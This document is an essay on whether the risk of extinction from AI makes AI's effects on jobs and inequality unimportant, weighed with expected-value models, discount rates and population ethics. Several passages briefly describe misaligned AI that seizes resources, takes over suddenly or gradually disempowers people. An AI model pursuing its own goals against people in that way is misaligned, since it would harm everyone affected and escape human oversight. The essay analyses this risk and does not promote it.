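# Does the Risk of Human Extinction Make AI's Effects on Jobs and Inequality Unimportant?

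## The claim, its four premises and the terms it uses

Debates about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) cover both its economic effects, such as job loss and rising inequality, and the possibility that systems more capable than people could cause human extinction. Some people who take extinction seriously argue that the economic effects hardly matter, because nobody would be left to benefit from a fair economy. David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal and founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that warns the public about AI, came close to this view in January 2026. Elon University in North Carolina had asked experts how people could become more resilient as AI plays a larger part in their decisions, work and daily lives. Krueger (2026) replied that the question assumed that humans would continue to exist. He wrote that reducing the risk of extinction should be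 "an overriding priority" and that "all other efforts at resilience are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". His main proposal was an international ban on developing more powerful AI.

Krueger's answer stood out from the others in Elon University's *Building Human Resilience for the Age of AI* (2026), which drew on 386 experts. Its co-author Janna Anderson said the central risk they saw was a slow loss of human agency rather than a single catastrophe. The sample was not random, so we cannot infer from it how common Krueger's view is among experts generally.

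At a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal made the reverse substitution, treating a warning about extinction as one about jobs. In Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he quotes an old sentence by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal then suggests that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, the senator's own biggest nightmare. Altman did not correct him, and predicted that GPT-4, OpenAI's model at the time, would automate some jobs entirely and that better ones would appear. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying alongside him, said he doubted that employment was Altman's worst fear and noted that Altman had never told the senators what was. Altman replied that the industry might "cause significant harm to the world", again without mentioning extinction.

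The sentence came from Altman's blog post *Machine intelligence, part 1* (2015), which doesn't mention jobs. Altman worried there that a machine pursuing some goal of its own would wipe people out because they were using resources it needed. Two weeks after the hearing, he publicly warned of extinction again. Bove (2023), in *Sam Altman and other technologists warn that A.I. poses a 'risk of extinction'*, reported that Altman and others ranked the danger with pandemics and nuclear war. Twitter users mocked Blumenthal's reading. The blogger jesswhittles, in *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, found the mockery reasonable but argued that job loss and extinction may be closer together than they sound.

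### What the terms mean

Labour-market outcomes are AI's effects on employment, wages and working conditions. Distributional outcomes are its effects on how income, wealth and the power that comes with them are divided among people and among countries. One common measure of distribution is the labour share, the part of national income that workers receive for their work, rather than the part that goes to owners of capital such as machines, land and company shares. If national income rises from 100 to 150 while total wages stay at 60, the labour share falls from 60 to 40 percent, even if no worker loses a job or takes a pay cut. Conversely, a state that taxed AI profits heavily and used the revenue to pay everyone an income could have mass unemployment but fairly little inequality.

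Human extinction means the death of every human being. Existential catastrophe covers extinction and any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Disempowerment means that humans are alive but no longer have meaningful influence over what happens to them. Most writers would count permanent disempowerment as an existential catastrophe. A point about extinction does not automatically apply to every existential catastrophe, because disempowered people could be comfortable or destitute, while the dead have no incomes at all.

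In *AI unemployment and AI extinction are often the same* (2026), Katja Grace, who is known for her surveys of AI researchers, gives a three-step argument for expecting AI to kill everybody. People will build AI that does everything better than humans, turn it into agents that act independently, and fail to give those agents the right goals. On the last step, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy told the podcast Triggernometry (2026) that nobody knows how to build a guarantee of human survival into these systems. Developers do not write them line by line, he says, but train them on data and then study the result, much as a biologist studies a new species. A system could also kill people without being hostile to them. Yampolskiy imagines one that cools the whole planet because its computers run more efficiently in the cold. A sceptic can reject any of the three steps. Training might get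 close enough to the right goals, for example, or people might keep the ability to switch the AI off. Even Krueger, who thinks extinction could be more likely than not, says it is "not guaranteed".

A good historical objection to the economic worry is that automation has been destroying jobs for centuries without leaving most people idle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction from AI, explains why in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013). Suppose a hot dog takes 2 units of labour and a bun takes 1, so that 30 units make 10 of each. If a machine cuts the hot dog to 1 unit, some workers move over to buns and the same 30 units make 15 of each. Everyone still works, and there is more to eat. But the economist Robin Hanson, whom Yudkowsky cites, expects this to hold only up to a point. At first, machines make people more productive at the jobs they keep,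 and wages rise. Later, machines take over the jobs, and wages can then fall as fast as the price of computing, because no employer will pay a person much more than the machine costs. Income shifts from workers to whoever owns the machines, and the labour share falls. AISafety.info's *What about technological unemployment from AI?* adds that displaced workers could learn new skills when change was fairly slow, but AI may move faster and affect more occupations at once. None of this requires mass unemployment, since a labour market can keep people employed and still become worse for them, as *Why I'm Worried About Job Loss + Thoughts on Comparative Advantage* argues.

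### Three readings of the claim

"Extinction makes jobs and inequality unimportant" can mean at least three things. The conditional reading is that economic outcomes would not matter if humanity died out. The comparative reading is that they matter less than extinction does. The dismissive reading is that they do not matter now, and a government or donor deciding what to do this year can ignore them.

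The conditional reading is close to a truism, and it is the literal meaning of Krueger's sentence, which contains an "if". It does not entail the dismissive reading. Suppose someone is waiting for the result of a test for a fatal disease. If the result is bad, their pension will be worth nothing to them, but it would be odd to conclude that it is worth nothing today, when they may well be healthy. In the same way, a fair economy keeps its value in every future where people survive. The conditional reading does not cover those futures, or the time before an extinction, when people still have to pay rent.

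The comparative reading, that extinction matters more than jobs and inequality, also isn't enough to justify neglecting them. Murder is worse than burglary, but the police still investigate burglaries. We can use a ranking to decide which problem to address first when we cannot address both, but anyone making this argument has to show that we cannot.

### The four premises

To get from the truism to the dismissive reading, a defender needs something like the following.

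1. Cancellation: if humanity goes extinct, how AI affected jobs, wages and inequality makes no difference to how well things turned out.
2. Larger stakes: even after weighting by probability, far more is at stake in extinction than in economic outcomes.
3. Better use of effort: work on economic outcomes takes money, talent or attention away from work against extinction, where it would do more good.
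4. Independence: economic outcomes affect neither the chance of catastrophe nor how good the long-run future is if humanity survives.

The argument depends on Cancellation more than it seems to. Without that premise, a fairer economy would be worth having whether or not humanity survived, and a pessimist about survival might have even more reason to want it soon, to make the remaining years good. Cancellation is most plausible for benefits decades away and least plausible for immediate ones, such as next month's wages.

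Cancellation alone would also prove too much. A large enough asteroid would cancel every pension, but nobody thinks this makes pensions unimportant, because the chance of an impact in any given year is tiny. The argument therefore needs the larger stakes premise, which should weight the stakes by their probability. People who agree about how bad extinction would be can still disagree about this premise because they give different odds or count different losses (only the lives of people now alive, or also those of everyone who might have lived later).

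Better use of effort depends on marginal value, the good done by the next unit of money or effort, rather than on the total size of a problem. The next million dollars is poorly spent on a huge problem if it achieves nothing there. Some of the support for this premise comes from Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. In a companion piece to the book, *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, he replies to campaigners who would prefer to talk about job loss or other familiar harms. He argues that time is plausibly short, and that responding to those issues does not address superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He has a point about messaging, since a government that hears only about layoffs probably won't ban superintelligence. But to show how far the solutions differ, he uses deepfakes and bioterrorism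 rather than wages or taxes, and he grants that there is some overlap. He also leaves open whether the economists who would work on unemployment insurance could do anything useful about extinction instead.

The independence premise is easy to overlook because people who make the argument seldom state it. It would be false if mass unemployment made catastrophe more likely, or if extreme inequality became permanent and spoiled the future for the survivors. Someone who cared only about extinction and the far future would then still have to care about jobs and inequality as a means to those ends. Grace goes further and regards the two risks as the same one in many cases.

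Together, the four premises would support the practical conclusion that the next bit of effort should never go to economic outcomes, though they would not show that losing a job does no harm. The practical conclusion is the version worth testing, because it is probably what most people mean when they call something unimportant in an argument about priorities.

### Who holds which version

Published defences of the dismissive reading are hard to find. Grace writes that some people who are extremely concerned about extinction are "perhaps even indifferent to total unemployment", but she names none of them. Yudkowsky came closest to stating the view openly in 2013, when he wrote that asking what a superintelligence would do to the labour market is like asking how the Moon crashing into the Earth would affect trade between the US and China. There would be effects, "but you'd be missing the point".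 In his view, if its builders got such a machine wrong, it would take the human species apart for its atoms, "after which human unemployment would be zero". If they got it right, everyone would live happily ever after.

This joke contains a real argument, though it differs from the one above. Yudkowsky expected AI to improve itself far past the human level before moderately capable systems had time to crowd people out of work, so no future would have masses of poor, unemployed humans living alongside superintelligent machines. Anyone who thinks such a future is possible has no reason to accept his conclusion. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, seems to think it is possible, though he also warns of catastrophe from AI. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, Nolan quotes Amodei's prediction that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to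 five years, and his fear of a concentration of wealth "that will break society". Yudkowsky's dismissal also applied only to very advanced AI. He took the unemployment of 2013 seriously enough to suggest cutting taxes on the poorest fifth of Americans.

A weaker position, "extinction first", is much more common and accepts only the comparative reading. Soares and Yudkowsky now hold it, treating job loss as secondary while saying in the same piece that it is a real issue. *Isn't the real concern technological unemployment?*, an older answer on AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk to newcomers, likewise calls unemployment "a real concern". It says the site's writers concentrate on extinction because a superintelligence able to outcompete many workers might also be able to kill everyone. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reasons in a similar way in *"Technological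 unemployment" AI vs. "most important century" AI*. Karnofsky argues that to put three million American truck drivers out of work for good, AI would have to beat them at essentially every task that anyone would pay for. Systems that good would not be far from ones that could do everything scientists and engineers do, and by then "we have bigger things to worry about", which is a comparative claim. On *Triggernometry*, after Yampolskiy had called AI safety the most important problem, the host Konstantin Kisin said that other concerns "seem rather trivial in comparison" but still asked about jobs. Yampolskiy answered at some length, including on what people lose when nobody needs their work.

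Krueger also belongs in this group, even though "meaningless" is a strong word. He discussed job displacement, among other topics, on the podcast For Humanity (2026). More importantly, he named two routes to extinction in his answer to Elon University. One is a sudden takeover by a rogue AI, and the other is gradual disempowerment, in which people hand over one part of society after another to AI, including the economy. He co-wrote a paper on this second route, and someone who believes in it can hardly accept independence.

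## How a risk of extinction changes the weight of economic outcomes

If humanity dies out in 2040, a pension reform that would have started paying out in 2041 benefits nobody. Cancellation, the first of the four premises, is right about that case. But a government choosing the reform today doesn't know whether humanity will die out in 2040, so it has to weight the benefits by the chance that people will be around to receive them. Suppose the reform would give those people 100 units of well-being and doesn't change the chance of extinction. If p is the chance of extinction before the payments start, the reform's expected value is 100 × (1 − p). That value is 90 when p is 10 percent, 50 when p is 50 percent, and 10 when p is 90 percent, and it reaches zero only when extinction is certain.

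A 90 percent risk of extinction would remove nine tenths of an economic policy's expected value, and a pessimist could reasonably drop some policies because of it. But a large policy could still matter a lot. Under that risk, helping 100 million people counts for as much as helping 10 million would if survival were certain, and few people would call that unimportant. The economist Ng (2016), writing about climate policy, holds that we should discount future welfare only for the uncertainty that it will come about. Ng also mentions the intuition that the likelier your house is to burn down, the less you will want to spend on decorating it. You might sensibly put off new wallpaper, but you would probably still fix the heating.

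### When the risk comes every year

Nobody knows when extinction might happen, so a yearly risk is often more realistic than a one-time risk. If the risk is r each year, the chance of surviving t years is (1 − r)^t, which is also the expected value of a benefit of 1 in year t. The table shows the total expected value of a policy that brings a benefit of 1 every year for 30 years.

| Yearly risk of extinction | Chance of surviving all 30 years | Share of the policy's value that remains |
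|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 94% | 97% |
| 1% | 74% | 86% |
| 2% | 55% | 74% |
| 10% | 4% | 29% |

If the risk of extinction is 10 percent a year, humanity almost certainly dies out within the 30 years, but the policy keeps 29 percent of its value because many of the early benefits arrive before extinction. A single benefit in year 30 would keep only 4 percent of its value.

British officials already discount most future benefits of public projects by 3.5 percent a year, under HM Treasury's *Discounting Green Book supplementary guidance* (2026). One percentage point of this is an allowance for "catastrophic risk", and the rest reflects impatience and the expectation that people will be richer. Officials still count a benefit 30 years away, but at about 36 percent of its face value.

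However, Freeman and Groom (2026) note in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent report for the Treasury, that the 1 percent combines existential risk with people's ordinary mortality and the chance that a project becomes obsolete. It is therefore not an estimate of the chance of human extinction. They would keep the figure but justify it as an adjustment for projects whose benefits shrink when the economy does badly. For projects that help most in a crisis, such as pandemic preparations, they recommend a total discount rate of 1.5 percent instead of their usual 3 percent.

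A disaster that people survive can increase the value of a policy that extinction would make worthless. Unemployment insurance, for example, becomes more valuable in a crash that puts millions out of work. So p should cover only outcomes in which the policy would make no difference, not every catastrophe that AI might cause.

### Futures in which the choice makes no difference

Suppose a government is choosing between two ways of supporting displaced workers. The first is worth 120 if humanity survives and the second is worth 100, but both are worth 0 if humanity goes extinct. If the probability of extinction is p under either option, the difference in expected value is 20 × (1 − p). This difference falls from 18 to 10 to 2 as p rises from 10 to 50 to 90 percent, but the first option remains better. Decision theorists call the general rule the sure-thing principle. If two options lead to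 the same result in some state of the world, we can ignore that state when choosing between them.

Some people who expect powerful AI apply this reasoning to their own lives. In *Personal AI Planning*, the blogger jefftk writes that very capable AI would probably turn out either very good or very bad, and that his savings would matter little either way because everyone would be rich or dead. He still saves for retirement because his personal decisions matter most if AI turns out to be not that big a deal.

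The risk of extinction does affect whether a policy is worthwhile when its costs and benefits come at different times. Suppose a retraining scheme costs 10 now and brings 15 after the danger has passed. If the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the expected benefit is 13.5 and the scheme is worth its cost, but at 50 percent the expected benefit falls to 7.5 and it is not. A serious risk of extinction therefore favours help that arrives soon over investments that take decades to pay off.

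*How much money should we be saving for retirement*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests a simple rule for how much individuals should cut their saving. They estimate the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time they retire, and save that percentage of what they would normally save. The post adds that a fuller calculation pointed to somewhat higher savings, and a small model can show why. Suppose someone divides one unit of income between now and retirement, and their well-being rises with the logarithm of what they spend, so that each extra pound is worth less than the one before. With no risk, they save half. With a 50 percent chance that the savings will be useless, they save a third, which is two thirds of the normal amount, not the half that the simple rule gives. The first pounds saved are the most valuable because they keep the person out of poverty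 if the world carries on.

Much the same should be true of a welfare state. Even under a high risk of extinction, the most basic protection against destitution may be well worth paying for, while more generous benefits become hard to justify. *You can't really bet on doom* points out that someone convinced that everyone will die by 2030 shouldn't save for retirement at all, but that is the special case in which p equals 1.

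### Hardship before a catastrophe

Extinction cannot cancel what people have already lived through. The economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, models the welfare of a typical person as

u(c) + (1 − δ)βV

where u(c) is the well-being they get from what they consume before the danger strikes, a period of about ten years in the main version of the model. The chance of extinction at the end of this period is δ, the well-being of the rest of their life is V, and β is a discount for delay. Jones uses the model to work out how much to spend on preventing extinction, but it is also helpful here, because (1 − δ) multiplies only V. If a worker loses their job in the first year and spends the other nine in poverty, that loss counts in full whether δ is 1 percent or 90 percent.

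A higher risk of extinction makes the coming decade a larger share of the years a person can expect to live. Suppose someone would have 40 equally good years left if there were no catastrophe. With no risk (and ignoring β), the next ten years are 25 percent of the total. With a 50 percent chance of extinction after ten years, they are 10 of an expected 25 years, or 40 percent. With a 90 percent chance, they are 10 of 13, or 77 percent. So someone who expects doom has more reason than an optimist to care about this decade's wages relative to later ones. In *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried*, the blogger thezvi reaches a similar practical conclusion, that a normal life is worth living even if doom is very likely relatively soon.

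A defender could answer that ten bad years are trivial next to human extinction. That may be true, but it is a claim about the second premise, larger stakes, and Cancellation does not support it.

### Putting survival and quality in one sum

The policies above leave the chance of catastrophe alone. To compare them with work that reduces it, we need a sum that includes both. The philosopher William MacAskill and his co-author Guive Assadi provide one in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and let K be the expected value of the future if we do avoid it. The letter b marks the baseline, in which someone simply wastes the money or time they have, and x marks the action under consideration. Then

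change in value = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

The first term is the action's existential impact, the part of its value that comes from changing the probability of catastrophe. The second is its trajectory impact, the part that comes from making the future better if no catastrophe occurs.

Suppose the probability of survival (Pb) is 0.9 and the value of the future if humanity survives (Kb) is 100, so the expected value of the future is 90. Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point, from 10 to 9 percent, adds 0.01 × 100 = 1. Making the surviving world 1 percent better without changing the risk adds 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, which is almost as much. Doing both adds 1.91, slightly more than the sum of the two, because the lower risk also makes it more likely that someone will be alive to enjoy the improvement.

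For a pessimist who puts Pb at only 0.1, reducing the risk by one percentage point is still worth 1, but making the surviving world 1 percent better is worth only 0.1. The world would have to become 10 percent better to match one point of risk reduction. The most support Cancellation can give to putting extinction first is that economic improvements are worth less as the risk rises, though they never become worthless.

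The second term can also be negative. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would remove a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioterrorism but make the future 5 percent worse by locking in authoritarian control. With Kb at 100, the gain is 1 and the loss is 5, so the government would do more harm than good. The example is part of their longer argument against caring only about existential risk.

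We should be careful with these numbers, because making the surviving world 1 percent better may be very hard. K covers the whole future, so a jobs programme that helped people for 30 years would barely change it if humanity survived for millions more, unless the programme had lasting effects. The second premise concerns how much weight those later people deserve. The formula also uses a future that is sure to end in catastrophe as its baseline, and it leaves out improvements within such a future. To include the worker from the previous example, who is poor for nine years before everyone dies, we would need to add a third term, (1 − Px) times whatever the action does for people before the catastrophe.

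### How likely is a catastrophe?

The weight that Cancellation removes depends on p, and published estimates of p run from almost 0 to almost 1. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, cites two prominent AI researchers, Yampolskiy, who puts the probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI at 99 percent, and Yann LeCun, who thinks it is effectively zero. Field also surveyed 111 AI experts, only about a tenth of those invited, but the survey did not produce a probability. About 77 percent agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

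The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) provides more precise figures from a survey of AI experts in May and June. The experts estimated the chance of a catastrophe directly caused by AI in which more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years. If AI progress is slow and AI remains a capable assistant to human workers, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If progress by 2030 is rapid, and AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates for the same years are 1, 5 and 10 percent.

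Even the higher figures for 2030 and 2050 work out to a risk of only about 0.2 percent a year, the top row of the table above. At that rate, a 30-year economic policy would keep about 97 percent of its value, even if every such catastrophe killed everyone. Many might not, and a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity would leave billions of people who still needed incomes.

Some published estimates are much higher, but they often describe events smaller than extinction. The same panel's median expert gives a 62 percent chance that by 2050 AI will cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does 100 billion dollars of damage. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of risk and gave 18 of them a more than 10 percent chance of causing "catastrophic" outcomes within five years. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or a financial loss of more than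 100 billion dollars. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the same study, the chance of a catastrophe from inequality and unemployment stayed above 10 percent even with practical countermeasures. Using these figures for p would be a mistake because an economic disaster could itself count as a catastrophe.

The older figure of 5 percent, which people still quote, comes from a 2023 survey of thousands of AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, it was the median answer for something like human extinction, although one version of the question got 10 percent. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the survey's framing of the question. The question covered "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" as well as extinction, so only the extinction part of that 5 percent clearly belongs in p.

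I would not put much trust in any of these numbers individually, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinctions.

Under the panel's median estimates, though, Cancellation removes at most about a tenth of the value of economic outcomes, even for benefits at the end of the century. Under Yampolskiy's estimate, it removes almost all the value of outcomes that would come after the catastrophe.

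### If time is short

A better defence of cancellation relies on the order of events. The harm from mass unemployment isn't cancelled if it comes before a catastrophe, but mass unemployment may not come first. Karnofsky, whose argument about truck drivers implied that lasting unemployment requires extremely capable AI, also sees "a solid chance" that AI will transform the world before it makes low-skilled workers unemployable. An AI that could do everything scientists and engineers do might still be poor at some physical work and social interaction. Displaced workers could still find jobs as carers, as interviewers who collect data from their neighbours, or perhaps on small, picturesque farms. These jobs might even pay well, because automation would have made society richer. In that case, AI could bring explosive growth or human extinction while almost everyone still had work.

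Forecasts of AI's effect on programming fit this order fairly well. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates when a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) moved the group's expected dates slightly earlier. A company could reach that point while carers and builders everywhere were still working.

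Suppose Karnofsky is right, and that transformative AI arrives in ten years with a one-time extinction risk of 50 percent. A policy that helps people equally in each of the next 30 years keeps all of its value for the first 10 years and half for the other 20, or 67 percent of its total expected value. A policy against lasting mass unemployment keeps only 50 percent, because it starts to help when the AI arrives. With a 90 percent risk, the first policy keeps 40 percent and the second keeps 10 percent. Under the timing argument, the unemployment policy therefore has no early benefits that escape the risk, but it still keeps (1 − p) of its expected value, where p is the extinction risk. If humanity survives, it would also face the full economic problem, since many people might have no work that anyone would pay them to do.

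Short timelines also limit which policies can help. If the AI is two years away, a tax reform that takes five years to pass cannot relieve any hardship before it arrives, and only quick measures such as cash payments are of much use.

It is uncertain whether time is that short. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts on when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance before 2100 and, assuming it does happen by then, expected it in 2050, with a one in four chance by 2039. On that timeline, ordinary wages would still matter for many years. But the panel may be underestimating the pace of progress. Its median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would complete software tasks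 that take a person 3.4 hours, with an 80 percent success rate. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

The timing argument is weakest in leaving out temporary unemployment, which Karnofsky sets aside because he sees no important difference between it and the job losses that economies have long absorbed. The rapid displacement and falling wages described earlier do not require an AI that beats people at everything. Both could begin years before any catastrophe, and workers would still have lost income even if extinction followed.

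## The argument from future generations

The larger stakes premise depends mostly on people who do not exist yet. They could vastly outnumber everyone alive today, and extinction would prevent all of their lives, which even a very deep recession would not do. In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Parfit (1984) compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a larger gap between peace and the first war, but he thought the gap between the two wars was "very much greater".

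If we count only deaths, most people are right. With 8 billion people alive, the first war would kill 7.92 billion and the second only 80 million more. But the 80 million survivors of the first war could rebuild civilisation. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so almost all of its possible history is still ahead.

Parfit thought that two different groups would agree with him. Classical utilitarians want the largest possible sum of happiness, most of which would lie in the future. Others care mainly about the highest achievements in science, art and moral progress, which are probably still to come. Parfit counted the advance towards a just worldwide community as moral progress, so someone could put preventing extinction first because they want humanity to have time to achieve justice.

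### Bostrom's figures

In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives are at stake. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would prevent more than ten trillion potential lives. The number is much larger if future minds could run on computers. Bostrom assumes that one star could power 10^42 operations per second and that a human brain needs about 10^17. The supercluster could then run 10^38 minds at once, and each second of delay would prevent about 10^29 lives.

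Bostrom concludes from this that utilitarians should make reducing existential risk their first, second, third and fourth priority, rather than developing technology as fast as possible. He reasons that a delay loses only a small part of the future, while extinction loses all of it. If the future would otherwise last a billion years, a one percentage point chance of losing it is as bad as a certain delay of 10 million years, far longer than any delay we could realistically cause. His conclusion is close to his Maxipok rule, which is to maximise the chance of an acceptable outcome.

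Economic harms look tiny on this scale even if humans never leave Earth. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) discusses a more modest scenario from Bostrom's later work, in which a billion people live on Earth for another billion years. That makes 10^16 lives of a hundred years each. Suppose AI damaged the economy so badly that it halved the lifetime well-being of all 8 billion people now alive, a loss equal to 4 billion whole lives. Reducing the chance of extinction by one in 2.5 million would save as many lives in expectation. By this reasoning, someone who could either prevent the entire depression or cut the risk of extinction by one in a million should cut the risk, and the case for doing so would be even stronger if the alternative were saving a few million jobs.

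The argument assumes that future lives count as much as present ones, even though those people will exist only if humanity survives. It also assumes that value adds up, so twice as many good lives are twice as good, and that we should judge gambles by their expected value. Bostrom says the argument also holds under weaker assumptions, including some discounting of the future. But the discounting has to be very mild. At a fixed 1 percent a year, a life a thousand years from now would count for less than a twenty-thousandth of a life today.

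### People who might never exist

On a person-affecting view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody. People who are never created lose nothing, so extinction is bad because of what it does to the people it kills. Bostrom himself considers this view and estimates that sudden extinction would take an average of about 40 years of life from each of the 6 billion people alive when he wrote. He puts that loss "in the same big ballpark" as world poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, preventing extinction would be very important but would not automatically come before everything else, and where someone should work would depend on what they could best contribute.

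He makes an exception for the case where living people have even a 1 percent chance of surviving for billions of years with the help of advanced technology. Extinction might then be astronomically bad for them too. A person-affecting utilitarian would also have a reason to develop the technology quickly, because people who die of old age before it arrives would lose that chance.

Person-affecting views face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose a government uses up natural resources that later generations will need. The policy also changes who meets whom and when they have children, so after a century or two it has produced an entirely different set of people. They are poorer than the people who would otherwise have lived, but without the policy they would never have been born. If their lives are worth living, the policy was not worse for any of them, and a person-affecting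 view has trouble explaining what was wrong with it.

The same difficulty affects the case for economic fairness. If an economy stayed brutally unequal for a thousand years, most of the people in it would owe their existence to the choices that produced it. So a person-affecting view gives full weight to next year's wages but loses much of the long-run case against inequality. Parfit thought we needed a better theory and admitted he had not found one. Still, Thorstad thinks neutrality about creating happy people might defeat the argument from future generations even if the number of future people is astronomical, while many other objections work better if estimates of that number are lowered first.

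### Limits on value and on gambling

One can also resist the argument by denying that value adds up without limit. Suppose the future can never be worth more than 1,000 times the lives of everyone now alive. If those lives count as 1, the depression that halved everyone's well-being would be a loss of 0.5, and extinction would be a loss of 1,000. Preventing the depression would then be worth 500 times as much as a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of extinction. But a cut of one percentage point would still be worth as much as preventing 20 such depressions, so with a limit of this size, economic outcomes can outweigh only small reductions in extinction risk.

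Parfit argued against limiting how much value the number of happy lives can add in any period. Few people would put a similar limit on the badness of suffering. If only the value of happy lives is limited, a large enough population would be bad overall even if nearly everyone in it were very happy, because the suffering of the miserable minority would eventually outweigh that limited value. We could avoid this by limiting both, but then further suffering would hardly matter once there was enough of it.

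Others object to relying on expected value when the probabilities are tiny. Philosophers call it fanaticism to let a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh a certain and substantial one. A donor who can either feed a thousand people or reduce the risk of extinction by one in a trillion may reasonably feed the people, even if reducing the risk has the higher expected value.

This objection is weaker when applied to governments. An international agreement on AI might reduce the risk by whole percentage points, and taking a reduction that large seriously doesn't require an unusual decision theory. Even for individuals, small contributions can add up. Parfit thought it was a mistake to ignore what many people do together because each person's effect is trivial, and his examples of harms caused in this way include unemployment and recession. Someone who dismisses a small contribution to AI safety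 because it is small should also dismiss a small contribution to fair wages.

### If another civilisation replaced ours

Bostrom's figures also overstate the loss if somebody else would eventually use the stars. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill thinks that if humans died out but most other mammals survived, there is a more than 50 percent chance that another species would build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50 percent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances are 50 percent, there is a 25 percent chance that our part of the universe would stay empty. Preventing extinction would then be worth about 75 percent less than Bostrom's figures suggest, assuming the replacements would be as good as us.

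A 75 percent reduction is small next to numbers like 10^16. It would raise the risk reduction that matches the depression in our example from one in 2.5 million to about one in 600,000. MacAskill's point about AI weakens the argument more. An AI that killed everyone would probably go on to build its own civilisation rather than leave the planet for another mammal to inherit. We can call that a disaster for the long-run future only if we judge that its civilisation would be worse than ours.

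Most people would make that judgement, and they may well be right (the AI might not even be conscious). But it compares the quality of different civilisations, so survival is not the only thing about the far future that we can judge. MacAskill sees no strong reason to compare an AI civilisation with a human one while refusing to compare a future dominated by the US with one dominated by China. We should also be able to compare equal and unequal human futures, if today's choices could make the difference last.

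### Why a high risk can make survival worth less

Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that a high risk of extinction often makes prevention less valuable, even though it seems to make prevention more urgent. He accepts that value adds up and that we should maximise expected value, and objects only to the arithmetic.

Let v be the value of one century of human life, and let r be the risk of extinction in each century. If both stay constant, and a century counts only if humanity survives it, the future is worth

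v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r)/r

If the risk of extinction is 20 percent per century, humanity will probably be gone within 500 years, so the future is worth only four centuries. If the risk is 0.1 percent per century, the future is worth 999 centuries.

Suppose we cut this century's risk by a fraction f and leave the risk in later centuries unchanged. Our chance of getting through the century rises by fr. Getting through it is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything after it. The gain is therefore fr × v/r = fv, which doesn't depend on the level of risk. If the risk is 20 percent, a 10 percent cut removes two percentage points and protects five centuries of value, for a gain of a tenth of a century's value. If the risk is 2 percent, the same cut removes only 0.2 points but protects 50 centuries of value, so the gain is the same.

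Economic harms are no longer negligible at this scale. If a depression halved the world's well-being for 20 years, the world would lose ten years' worth of well-being, or a tenth of a century's worth. Under Thorstad's assumptions, preventing that depression would be worth as much as cutting this century's extinction risk by a tenth.

Thorstad then allows later centuries to be more valuable than ours, since they might have more people or better lives. The table shows how much a 10 percent cut in this century's risk is worth, in multiples of the present century's value.

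| Value of the Nth century from now | Risk 20% per century | Risk 2% | Risk 0.2% | Risk 0.02% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as today | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| N times today's | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 500 |
| N² times today's | 4.5 | 495 | 49,950 | about 5 million |
| N³ times today's | 60.5 | 73,505 | about 75 million | about 75 billion |

Value could grow with the cube of time if people spread through space in every direction at a steady speed. The enormous values are all on the right, where the risk is low, so they don't apply for someone who thinks we face a 20 percent risk every century. Lasting protection doesn't add much for such a pessimist either. If every century has the same value and the risk is 20 percent, cutting the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths would be worth 45 centuries.

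Thorstad's *Three mistakes* applies similar reasoning to Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives. For humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk per century would have to be less than about two in a million. That is roughly a hundred thousand times lower than the 15 to 20 percent that many longtermists estimate for this century. If the risk stays high in later centuries, nothing we do in this one could reduce the total risk over a billion years by even a millionth of a percentage point.

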